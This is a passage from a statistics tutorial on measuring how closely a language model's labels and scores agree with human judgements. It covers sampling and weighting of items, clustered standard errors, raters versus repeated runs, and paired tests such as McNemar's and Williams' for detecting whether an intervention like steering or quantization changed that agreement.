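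Two such maps can show the same structure in different positions, because the judgements don't determine which way is up or how large the map is. Procrustes analysis moves, rotates and rescales one map to bring its points as close as possible to the matching points on the other. The measure of agreement is then

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) / (squared distances of the human points from their centre)

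An R² of 1 means that the maps coincide after the adjustment. For example, if people's map places apples near oranges and both far from yoga balls, a model whose map is the same but upside down and twice as large has an R² of 1.

Studdiford and colleagues call the result an upper bound because the adjustment makes the model's agreement look as high as possible. Two unrelated maps of 46 randomly scattered points would still have an average R² of about 0.03. R² also depends on how well a flat map can represent the judgements. A map needs many triplets, and one built from too few can differ from the human map through noise alone, so it is sensible to compare the model's R² with the R² between maps built from two halves of the human data.

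### Which measure for which data

| Type of data | Suitable measure | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered marks with a few steps | Linearly weighted kappa or ordinal alpha | Whether the model is too harsh or too generous |
| Scores whose values matter | Mean difference with limits of agreement, plus absolute-agreement ICC or CCC | Bias that varies along the scale |
| Scores used only for ranking | Spearman or Kendall, or pairwise accuracy if ties are common | Uniform shifts |
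| Average scores of whole systems | Pairwise accuracy between systems, with an item-level figure beside it | Errors on single items |
| Shares of unordered answers | Total variation or Jensen-Shannon | Which people gave which answer |
| Shares of ordered answers | Wasserstein | Which people gave which answer |
| Similarity judgements | Procrustes R² | Differences in overall scale |

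## Choosing items, raters and repeated runs

An agreement figure generalizes to new cases only if its items were sampled from a larger population in a known way. For a chatbot's safety filter, that population could be every response from last month, one response per distinct prompt, or only the responses that users reported. A prompt that ten thousand people typed counts ten thousand times in the first population and once in the second. The same filter can therefore have a different correct figure for its agreement with people in each population.

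Dropping cases that are hard to score also changes the population. Italy's research evaluation agency checked a scoring formula, based on citations and journal rankings, against peer review. It sampled 9,199 articles but left out about 1,600 for which the formula gave no clear score. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2018), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, reanalysed the data and got a weighted kappa of 0.34 for the remaining articles. When they included the omitted articles and gave them no credit for agreement, kappa fell to 0.23.

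### Drawing and weighting the items

Simple random sampling gives every case the same chance of selection. It needs no weights, but it yields few rare cases. If 5% of a chatbot's responses are harmful, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 harmful ones.

Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number of cases from each. If every stratum supplies the same fraction of its cases, the items still need no weights. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) drew 1,497 of the 12,032 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark this way, keeping its 14 subjects in proportion.

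If the fractions differ, each item must count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. With π for that chance, N for the size of the population, and a match scored 1 and a mismatch 0, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of raw agreement is

(1/N) · Σ match / π

A case with a 1 in 100 chance of selection appears in about one sample out of 100 and counts as 100 cases when it does. It therefore counts once on average, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every case had some chance of selection. For kappa, Baccini and colleagues estimate each cell of the table in this way and then apply the usual formula. The result is slightly biased, but negligibly so in large samples.

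Suppose 5% of responses are harmful, and an earlier screening has separated them from the rest without error. A researcher draws 200 harmful and 200 harmless responses. The model labels 160 of the harmful responses and 10 of the harmless ones as harmful. Each response's weight is its stratum's share of the population divided by that stratum's share of the sample, which is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for harmful responses and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for harmless ones.

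| | Unweighted | Weight | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| People harmful, model harmless | 40 | 0.1 | 4 |
| People harmless, model harmful | 10 | 1.9 | 19 |
| Both harmless | 190 | 1.9 | 361 |
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | | 0.94 |
| Kappa | 0.75 | | 0.55 |

Without weights, raw agreement is too low because the sample has too many responses that are hard for the model, and kappa is too high because harmful responses look far more common than they are. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* found that kappa for hospital records also changed when the sampling method changed how common each illness was in the sample.

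Weighting removes the bias but not the cost in precision. The standard error of raw agreement in this example is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a simple random sample of 400. In return, the standard error for agreement on harmful responses alone drops from about 9 points to 3. So drawing half of the sample from harmful responses makes sense if they matter in their own right. For the most precise overall figure, Neyman allocation sets the number of items from stratum h in proportion to

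W(h) · σ(h)

where W is the stratum's share of the population and σ is the standard deviation of matches within it. Here that would mean about 35 harmful responses out of 400. Nobody knows σ beforehand, so it has to come from a pilot, and *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling (2019)* warns that too much of this exploration results in almost uniform sampling.

The weighted figure can also rest on very few items. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales (2026)*, a clinician checked a language-model panel's judgements of whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. The audit drew about equally from four groups that made up 82.1%, 8.2%, 5.8% and 4.0% of the cases. After weighting, kappa was 0.67 if cases the clinician found ambiguous counted as half a match, and 0.97 if they counted as a full match. The reported percentages imply only 32 audited cases,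 so each case from the largest group carries about a tenth of the total weight. The raw agreement of 81.3% reported with the 0.67 appears to be unweighted (26 out of 32), in which case the two figures describe different populations.

If steering makes a chatbot less harmful, harmful responses may fall from 5% to 3% of its output, and weights based on the old responses will be wrong for the new ones. Stratifying by prompt is safer because the intervention can't change the prompts.

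Importance sampling gives each case its own chance of selection, usually a higher one where the model seems likely to be wrong. *Needle in a Haystack (2020)*, which deals with very rare classes, describes it as better than stratified sampling at reducing variance. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation (2024)* suggests that unequal chances add little once there are many strata with Neyman allocation. These views are compatible because using many narrow strata comes close to giving each case its own chance. The main danger is that a case with a tiny chance of selection gets a huge weight, so one unexpected mismatch can change the estimate substantially.

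Active sampling uses the labels collected so far to choose which items to label next. It works for measurement if the researcher records each item's chance of selection at every step. Items chosen to improve a model (active learning) usually lack this record and tend to be difficult.

Unweighted hard items are especially misleading in a study of an intervention. Suppose a model effectively answers some yes-or-no items at random, with equal chances of yes and no. If a researcher selects those items on which it disagreed with people and asks them again after the intervention, agreement will rise from 0% to about 50% even if the intervention did nothing.

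### The precision of a baseline

The 95% confidence intervals below are for simple random samples of independent items. The kappa column is for data with the same proportions as the earlier table, which has counts of 40, 10, 20 and 30.

| Items | Raw agreement of 75% | Kappa of 0.40 | Correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% to 82% | 0.22 to 0.58 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 400 | 71% to 79% | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.53 to 0.66 |
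| 1,600 | 73% to 77% | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many items. The Italian articles roughly follow this pattern. The interval for weighted kappa was 0.13 to 0.33 with 198 articles in civil engineering, 0.25 to 0.38 with 438 in mathematics and informatics, and 0.30 to 0.37 with 1,602 in medicine. Detecting a change requires a separate calculation, because the same items appear before and after the intervention.

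### Items from the same source

Items from one document or template tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less information than an independent item would. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)*, two experts agreed on whether a reviewer's point was correct in 85.8% of 908 cases, but the points came from reviews of 27 papers. The margin of error is somewhere between about 2 percentage points, which assumes all the points are independent, and about 13, which counts each paper only once.

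Miller gives a standard error that adjusts for this. With s for an item's score (1 for a match), s̄ for the mean score, n for the number of items, c for the cluster of related items, and SE for the ordinary standard error,

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

The triple sum covers every pair of different items in the same cluster and is positive when their scores rise and fall together. One can instead add up the scores' deviations from the overall mean within each cluster and square each cluster's total. Summing these squares, dividing by n² and taking the square root then gives the same standard error.

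The 68 moral sentences in the earlier example are four versions of each of 17 actions, and the model matches people on 51 of them. Those matches could be spread so that the model matches people on all four versions for eight actions, three versions for five, two versions for two, and none for the other two. The average is three matches per action, so the actions in these groups differ from it by +1, 0, −1 and −3 respectively. The squared differences for all 17 actions add up to 28, which gives a standard error of √28/68 = 0.078, compared with 0.053 for independent items. The interval widens from 65–85% to 60–90%, and with only 17 clusters even this is probably a little too narrow.

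Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.10 times the ordinary ones on the RACE-H benchmark, 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same questions in several languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, where many questions share a passage. At a ratio of 3.05, the questions provide about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions. It is therefore better to add new passages than more questions about the existing ones.

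Another option is a mixed model, which estimates how much scores vary between clusters. Mandujano Reyes found that when yes-or-no data are weakly clustered, the model can estimate this variation as zero and so miss the clustering.

The matching bootstrap resamples whole clusters. For the 68 sentences, each round draws 17 actions at random with replacement and keeps all four versions of each. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing language models, provides this procedure, which also works for coefficients that have no convenient formula. If the sample was stratified, the bootstrap should draw within each stratum, as in *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares two models' labels for research papers.

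### More items or more raters

Suppose a researcher can pay for B ratings and collects k of them for each of n items, so that n = B/k. If the result is a plain average over items, such as the mean difference between the model's scores and people's, its variance is

σ²(item)/n + σ²(rater)/(n·k) = ( k·σ²(item) + σ²(rater) ) / B

Here σ²(item) is how much the true difference varies between items, and σ²(rater) is how much individual ratings vary around an item's average. The variance is smallest when k = 1, so the money is always better spent on new items than on extra ratings. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion from machine translation data in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They recommend one rating each for as many items as the budget allows, but note that other tasks may have different noise.

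This reasoning fails when the researcher needs to know how opinion is divided on each item. Having few raters per item inflates the total variation distance. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split, even a model that reproduces the split perfectly has an average distance of 0.48 with one rater per item and 0.09 with 20. Adding items doesn't reduce this inflation, because it is a bias rather than random error.

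*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated the choice between more items and more raters per item, using data on toxicity, chatbot safety and other subjective tasks. One simulated model answered exactly as people did, and the other had 30% noise mixed in. For toxicity, a test of raw agreement with the majority needed at least 2,500 ratings to tell the two models apart, and worked best with one rating per item. A test of total variation needed only 1,000 ratings, with 120 per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten.

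That advice suits studies of how opinion is divided, but a thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight items, too few to represent a varied population. The confidence interval for total variation was also narrowest with five ratings per item, not 120. The simulated models gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so the results don't separate the benefit of more raters from that of more model runs.

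Ratings are also clustered by rater, because a harsh rater who labels 200 items pushes all 200 ratings in the same direction. In the toxicity data, the same people rated whole batches of 20 comments. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the simulation in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. Detecting a difference in raw agreement took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored who had rated what, and 2,500 when it resampled batches together with their raters. A bootstrap used to support a claim about people in general should therefore resample raters as well as items.

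### Designs with a shared core

If each item has only one rating, human-human agreement can't be measured. A common compromise is to have all raters label a shared core set and divide the remaining items among them. With five raters and 1,000 ratings, all five could label the same 50 items, and each could label another 150 alone. This covers 800 items, compared with 200 if everyone labelled everything.

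The core should be a random sample of the same population, and raters shouldn't know which items belong to it. The other items should go to raters at random, or one rater may end up with the hardest cases. For the main agreement figure, the analyst can pick one label at random for each core item, because mixing majority labels with single ones would hold the model to different standards on different items.

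Raters can also share items without any item being rated by everyone. In Riley and colleagues' English–German data, seven translators rated seven sets of documents, with three translators per set and three sets per translator, so every translator shared documents with some of the others. Correcting for chance agreement needs care when raters share few items. *Sparse Probability of Agreement (2022)* explains that the usual correction is biased because it divides by an estimate from the same few labels, although the bias shrinks as the data grow.

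Riley and colleagues also recommend giving raters equal workloads and having the same rater judge every system's output for a given input. When an intervention changes a model's text, one person should therefore rate both the old and the new response to a prompt, preferably without knowing which is which. Otherwise, a lenient rater who happens to get more of the new responses could make the intervention look better than it is.

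### Random variation in the model's answers

Language models usually choose each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Let x be the probability that the model's answer to an item matches the reference label, and σ² the average variance between runs of the same item. With K runs of each of n items, Miller shows that the variance of the average is

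( Var(x) + σ²/K ) / n

If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per item cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. Four runs therefore reduce the variance as much as doubling the number of items would, and they need no new human labels. Adding runs cannot cut the variance by more than two thirds, because it doesn't reduce the part that comes from the choice of items. The runs of one item form a cluster, so 400 items with four runs each do not count as 1,600 independent items.

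Averaging matches with the human label over repeated runs measures how well a typical answer agrees with people. Comparing the majority answer from several runs with the label measures a different system, which usually has higher agreement. Either method is legitimate, but the number of runs per item, K, must be the same before and after the intervention. Claims about particular items need more runs than claims about averages. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), classifications of single items came steadily closer to those based on 20 responses as the number of responses rose from 5 to 15.

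When the answer is a single token, the researcher can read off the probability of the matching answer, which removes the noise from sampling answers. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is a poor substitute because it can change the agreement rate itself. If the chance of a match varies evenly from one third to 1 across yes-or-no items, the model matches people 67% of the time at normal temperature but 75% at temperature zero, where it always gives its likelier answer. An intervention that only made the model more decisive could presumably raise agreement in the same way.

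Rerunning the same prompt does not show how much agreement depends on its wording. *Stanford AIMS Lab's Reliability*, a textbook chapter, treats wording, random sampling, raters and the choice of items as separate sources of variation. Suppose agreement varies between equally sensible wordings with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A baseline from a single wording is then uncertain by about 6 points as an estimate of agreement on the task in general, even with a million items. Using five wordings reduces this uncertainty to about 2.6 points.

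The order of the options also matters, as it did for the machine judges above that changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. With two options, the simplest remedy is to run both orders and average the matches. With more, the researcher can rotate the options so that each appears equally often in every position. Both conditions should use the same wordings and orders for each item, or the effect of a prompt change could be mistaken for an effect of the intervention.

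### What to fix before the intervention

Once researchers have seen the effect of an intervention, almost every remaining choice can bend the result. Before running it, they should fix:

- the items, with their strata, clusters and chances of selection
- the exact prompts, including the order of the options
- the model version, temperature, maximum answer length and number of runs
- the human labels and the rule for combining them
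- the agreement coefficient, the weights, and the treatment of ties and unusable answers

Human labels may need revision before they are analysed. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree (2026)*, two annotators trained on a practice case outside the sample, finalised their guideline and then independently labelled 120 records of AI agents at work. On one of three questions they agreed only 65% of the time. Following a procedure fixed in advance, they held one meeting, revised the guideline and labelled that question again. Raw agreement rose to 74%, but kappa went from 0.32 to 0.31, so the meeting may mostly have led them to use the more common label more often. The procedure still prevented them from repeating the exercise until agreement looked good. They then settled the remaining disagreements and finalised the labels before any analysis.

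If the intervention produces new text, people can't label it beforehand, but researchers can still fix the guideline, how they recruit raters and how they assign responses to raters.

Finally, researchers should choose the steering setting on one portion of the items and test it once on the rest. Steering requires a choice of layer, direction and strength, and people usually try many combinations. If 20 unrelated settings all have no effect, and each measured change has a standard error of 2 points, the best will appear to gain nearly 4 points on average. All items from one document or template must go into the same portion, since a setting tuned on three versions of a sentence has in effect been tuned on the fourth too.

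## Testing whether agreement changed

The effect of an intervention on agreement is the agreement after it minus the agreement before it, on the same items and with the same human labels. For raw agreement on n items,

Δ = (matches after − matches before) / n

Because the labels stay fixed, differences between raters can't create a change where there is none. Mistakes in the labels can make a real change look smaller, though. If a share e of yes-or-no labels are mistakes, unrelated to what the model does, the measured change is (1 − 2e) times the change measured with labels free of those mistakes. With 10% mistakes, a five-point drop in agreement appears as a four-point drop.

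### Answers can change while agreement does not

A model can change many of its answers even when Δ is zero. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied compressed models, mostly ones whose weights had been rounded to fewer bits (quantization). With six such methods on seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Accuracy is agreement with an answer key, so the same can happen to agreement with human labels.

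The flips cancel even though a question with four options has three wrong answers and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. Margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. On the MMLU benchmark, 4-bit rounding changed 5.0% of Llama 2 70B's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. Many of the changed wrong answers become correct.

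Their count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would add 20–40%. Δ also misses these changes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) separates three stages that an end result combines: how far the model's output probabilities move, how many decisions change as a result, and how many final answers change. The probabilities can move a long way without changing decisions. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, deleted six layers from a small model that picks between named options. Only 0.9% of its decisions changed on the kinds of item it was trained for, but its calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. On questions from public benchmarks, the same deletion changed 9.1% of decisions.

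An intervention study should therefore report the share of answers that changed alongside Δ, and give gains and losses as shares of the same total. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) shortened the documents that models read before answering. On one benchmark, this corrected 19.1% of all answers and made 35.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give the net change, because the second is a share of a smaller group.

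### McNemar's test

Suppose a model labels 400 items before and after an intervention, and a researcher records whether each label matches the human one:

| | After: match | After: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: match | 262 | 38 | 300 |
| Before: no match | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

Agreement falls from 75% to 70%. The 344 items with the same result both times contribute nothing to the difference, which comes entirely from the 56 discordant items. If the intervention had no effect on agreement, each discordant item would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test asks whether 38 losses and 18 gains are too uneven for that. With b for the losses and c for the gains,

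χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 56 = 7.14

which gives a p-value of 0.008. The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives 0.011. The standard error of the change is

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n = √55 / 400 = 0.0185

so the 95% confidence interval runs from −8.6 to −1.4 points.

An unpaired test treats the two figures as if they came from different sets of 400 items. It gives a standard error of 3.2 points, an interval from −11.2 to 1.2 points, and a p-value of 0.11. Comparing two separate confidence intervals also ignores the pairing. The intervals are 71% to 79% around 75% and 66% to 74% around 70%, and they overlap even though the paired test shows a clear drop.

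*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares five variants of the paired test on simulated data. All five kept the false positive rate within about one point of 5%. The ordinary McNemar test, the mid-p variant and the paired bootstrap detected a real difference 79% of the time, against the 80% expected in theory. The exact test and the continuity-corrected test detected it 76% of the time. The choice of variant rarely matters except in borderline cases. For example, when two models differ by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, the ordinary test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054. Researchers should therefore name the variant before they see the data. Chandrahas's software library uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items, which is a reasonable default.

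These methods require researchers to match each item's result before the intervention with its result afterwards. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 problems per condition but had not linked them across conditions, so it had to compare averages from three runs. Linking the results would have allowed a paired test without further model calls.

McNemar's test also works for yes-or-no outcomes other than a match. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) used it to test whether altering a clinical text changed how often all the annotators gave the same answer. This check is useful when an intervention makes a model write new text that people must judge, since they may find the new text harder or easier to agree about.

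### Kappa, alpha and correlations

There is no equally simple test for a change in kappa or alpha, but the researcher can use a bootstrap that resamples whole items. Each draw takes an item's human label and the model's labels before and after the intervention. The researcher computes the change in kappa for each resampled set, and the spread of these changes gives the confidence interval. Resampling the two conditions separately would lose the pairing between an item's before and after labels. Related items should also be drawn together as a group.

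Suppose people say yes to exactly half of the 400 items. Chance agreement is then 0.5 whatever the model's yes rate, so kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one. Kappa falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and the interval for the change is roughly −0.17 to −0.03, twice as wide as the interval for raw agreement. If people say yes to some other share of the items, kappa can also change because the model's yes rate changes, and the bootstrap accounts for this.

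Two correlations with the same human ratings need a test that allows for their overlap. As *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) explains, Williams' test takes as its null hypothesis that the two correlations are equal in the population. If h stands for the human ratings, b for the model's ratings before and a for its ratings after, the test statistic is

t = (r_hb − r_ha) · √( (n − 1)(1 + r_ba) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r_hb + r_ha)²(1 − r_ba)³ ) )

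where K = 1 − r_hb² − r_ha² − r_ba² + 2·r_hb·r_ha·r_ba, and the result is compared with a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

Researchers most easily forget r_ba, the correlation between the model's ratings before and after the intervention. Suppose the model's correlation with human ratings drops from 0.60 to 0.55 on 400 items. If the two sets of model ratings correlate at 0.90, t is 2.78 and p is 0.006. If they correlate at 0.50, t is 1.30 and p is 0.19. The same drop is much stronger evidence that agreement changed when the intervention has left most of the ratings nearly as they were.

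Steiger's test serves the same purpose but first transforms the correlations so that their errors are closer to normal. The R package cocor offers both tests, and *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) used it to compare measures of how hard a text is to read. With few items, even large differences between correlations can be statistically insignificant. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) applied Williams' test to 40 dialogues. The correlation with a human rater's scores was 0.309 for one language model's scores and 0.015 for a measure of word overlap, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

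Williams' test assumes normally distributed scores, but ratings are often far from normal. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) compared the test with resampling methods in a simulation. The simulation used an automatic measure of summary quality and a worse version of it that used only some of each summary's words. Williams' test almost never detected that the full measure was better, and a permutation test detected it most often.

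They blame the modest correlations in their data, and they have some evidence. Williams' test found 81 significant differences in 231 comparisons among measures of translation quality with an average correlation of about 0.9, but only three when they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6. However, the simulation's summaries came from only 16 systems, which must be part of the reason. With 400 separate items, the test can detect a small drop from 0.60, as in the example above.

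To test an intervention with a permutation test, the researcher swaps each item's "before" and "after" ratings with probability one half, recomputes the difference between the two correlations, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the observed one. Deutsch and colleagues standardise both sets of scores first, because swapping scores on different scales would distort the correlations. Standardising is fine for correlations, but it removes any uniform shift in the scores, so it is unsuitable for testing absolute agreement. For yes-or-no matches, the procedure is the same as the exact McNemar test.

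The permutation test assumes that the two conditions are interchangeable in every respect. An intervention can change how often the model outputs "yes" without changing kappa. The assumption then fails, and the p-value for kappa may be inaccurate. The paired bootstrap estimates the change in kappa and is safer when label rates change.

### Several answers to each item

If the model answers each item several times in both conditions, the test must treat the runs of each item as a group. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested an addition to a robot's control system on fixed scenes, with three pairs of runs for each scene. McNemar's test would have counted each scene's three pairs as independent, so the paper relies on a bootstrap that resamples whole scenes.

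A mixed model is an alternative that also copes with missing runs and unequal numbers of them. One version for matches is

log-odds(match) = μ + β·after + u(item) + v(item)·after

where "after" is 1 for runs with the intervention and 0 otherwise. The average effect is β, u allows some items to be easier than others, and v allows the intervention to help on some items and hurt on others. Leaving out v would treat ten runs of one item as ten separate pieces of evidence about β, which makes the p-value too small. Leaving out u wastes the pairing. When Mandujano Reyes compared language models with a term for the subject of each question but none for the question itself, the standard error of a difference was 0.0157. Adding the missing term brought it down to 0.0130.

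If every item has the same number of runs, the simplest method is nearly as good. It averages the matches for each item in each condition, then runs a paired t-test on the averages.

### The same agreement with different errors

The earlier table of 100 items had the counts 40, 10, 20 and 30. Suppose an intervention makes the model more reluctant to say yes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 40 | 30 |
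| People yes, model no | 10 | 20 |
| People no, model yes | 20 | 10 |
| Both no | 30 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model's yes rate | 60% | 40% |
| Share of people's yes items it misses | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people's no items it labels yes | 40% | 20% |

Phi, Fleiss' kappa, alpha, AC1 and balanced accuracy don't change either. If "yes" means that a post is harmful, a moderator would notice that the altered model misses twice as many harmful posts and wrongly flags half as many harmless ones.

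The simplest case that would produce these counts is that 20 answers switched from yes to no, ten on items where people had said yes and ten on items where people had said no. The model then lost ten matches with the human judgements and gained ten, so McNemar's test on matches gives p = 1. Applied to the model's labels instead, the test compares 20 switches from yes to no with none from no to yes, and p is about 0.000002. Applied separately to each group of items, it gives p = 0.002 where people said yes, with ten new misses and none corrected, and p = 0.002 where people said no, with ten false alarms removed and none added.

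Error types and label rates need their own tests. Yes-or-no labels need three McNemar tests: one on the model's overall yes rate, one on the items people labelled yes, and one on the items they labelled no. For graded scores, a paired t-test on the model's scores can detect a uniform shift, which correlations can't. Steering could cause either kind of change, because a later threshold in the model can turn a uniform push into more or fewer yes answers, whether or not the model has become better at telling the items apart.

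### How many items a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size when the change is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With δ for the change and ψ for the share of discordant items, McNemar's test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · ψ / δ² = 7.85 · ψ / δ²

items, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Discordant items | Items needed for a 5-point change | Items needed for a 2-point change |
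|---|---|---|
| 6% | 190 | 1,200 |
| 14% | 440 | 2,700 |
| 30% | 940 | 5,900 |

In the worked example, 14% of items are discordant, so its 400 items give slightly less than 80% power to detect a five-point change and would usually miss a two-point change. The table shows that an intervention that produces many discordant items is harder to test than one that produces few, if the net effect is the same. ψ depends on the model, the items and the strength of the intervention, so the researcher needs a pilot to estimate it.

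An unpaired test would need about 1,250 items to detect the drop from 75% to 70%, nearly three times as many. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between matching before and matching after, and is about 1/(1 − ρ). Kotawala measured it in 40 comparisons between five language models on four benchmarks. Pairing cut the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15, and in half of the comparisons the factor was between 1.60 and 2.75. A model before and after a mild intervention should be more alike than two different models, so the saving will often be larger. Miller recommends publishing ρ, because a reader can then work out the paired standard error from the two separate ones:

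SE(paired) = √( SE_before² + SE_after² − 2ρ · SE_before · SE_after )

Many sample-size calculators only handle unpaired comparisons, and correcting their output by hand is risky. For scores of 65% and 60% with ρ = 0.30, a paired comparison requires 1,028 items. Kotawala found that the popular program G*Power gives 736 per group. A user who multiplies this by 1 − ρ to allow for the pairing would get 515, about half the number required.

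A significant result can also come from a test with too few items. The test of the HellaSwag gap (p = 0.049) used only about half the questions needed for 80% power. If the true gap equalled the observed one, a repeat with the same number of questions would reach significance only about half the time. Significant results from such small tests also tend to overstate the change, because only the larger estimates reach significance.

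More runs per item can be cheaper than more items. With K runs per item in each condition, x for an item's probability of a match and σ² for the average variance between runs, the variance of the measured change is

( Var(x_after − x_before) + (σ²_before + σ²_after)/K ) / n

Differences in difficulty between items limit how much extra runs can help when measuring a single baseline, but most of those differences cancel when comparing agreement on the same items before and after an intervention. For a mild intervention, the first term may be close to zero, so that nearly all the noise comes from the randomness of the answers, which more runs reduce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in comparisons between language models, this randomness usually outweighs the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50%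 must differ by 11 points to reach significance with one run each and an unpaired test. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to eight points, and doing both lowers it to between two and four.

### Rerunning the unaltered model

Some answers change between runs even without an intervention. To find out how many, researchers can run the unaltered model a second time with the same settings and compare the two runs exactly as they would compare outputs from before and after the intervention.

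The results vary so much that it isn't safe to borrow a figure from another study. *WatchPoint* (2026) had the same model attempt 980 web-development tasks twice at temperature 0, and 11.5% of the tasks flipped between pass and fail. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), also at temperature 0, between 0.7% and 2.7% of items ever flipped, depending on the model. Khan and Tiwari reran their full-precision model with different batch sizes and item orders, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed. Long tasks with many steps presumably give small differences more chances to grow.

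Even for one model, a single rerun can give a misleading estimate of the noise. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) restarted a 4-bit model twice. The second and third runs differed from each other in four decisions, but each differed from the first in 22. Rounding the weights to 4 bits had changed about 136 decisions, so the noise was roughly a sixth of the effect. Restarting another model changed no decisions at 16 bits but changed 20 at 4 bits. An altered model may be less stable than the original, so researchers should rerun both.

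*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), which tests AI agents that fix software bugs, warns that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed and so does not measure how much a repeated run would differ. The p-value can still be valid. If answers vary independently from item to item, randomness turns matches into mismatches as often as the reverse, and the test already allows for this. But the test can't distinguish discordant items (those that switched between match and mismatch) that the intervention caused from those that would have appeared anyway. It also can't account for anything that affects a whole run, such as a server change between the "before" and "after" runs. Alternating the two conditions reduces that risk.

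*DecoyCount* (2026) ran every model three times in every condition and found a typical standard deviation of 0.70 points between runs. It therefore counted two single runs as different only if they were at least about 1.9 points apart (1.96 × √2 × 0.70). This is a good minimum, but the standard deviation ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points across combinations of model and condition, so one threshold is too strict for some models and too lenient for others. Reruns on the same questions also don't measure how the result would vary with other questions. A change should both exceed the noise between runs and pass a paired test across questions.

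### Claims that nothing changed

Researchers often want to show that an intervention did not change agreement, for instance that removing a harmful tendency did not affect a model's grading. A large p-value can't establish this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a test with a small enough sample can't detect any change.

An equivalence test works like the non-inferiority test in AltRA-Test, but in both directions. The researcher chooses a margin m, the smallest change that would matter, then uses two one-sided tests (TOST) to check whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall of at least that size. With the usual 5% level for each test, they do so if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −m and +m.

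Suppose 29 of the 400 items match the human judgement only before the intervention and 27 match only after it. Agreement falls by half a percentage point, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.79. But the 90% interval for the change runs from −3.6 to 2.6 points, so the data can't establish equivalence within three points. If 14% of items are discordant, as here, and there is no true change, a study needs about 1,300 items for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within three points, and about 3,000 for a margin of two points.

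The choice of margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose three points on a 100-point scale because that was about a fifth of a standard deviation of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between raters. The comparison with rater disagreement also works well for studies of agreement with people. By contrast, *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of five points to argue against an effect it had defined as five points or more, and acknowledges that the two are compatible.

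Researchers sometimes compute the smallest margin their data would pass afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and rightly calls the results exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are negligible. One of its bounds was 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper advises treating any bound that wide as inconclusive.

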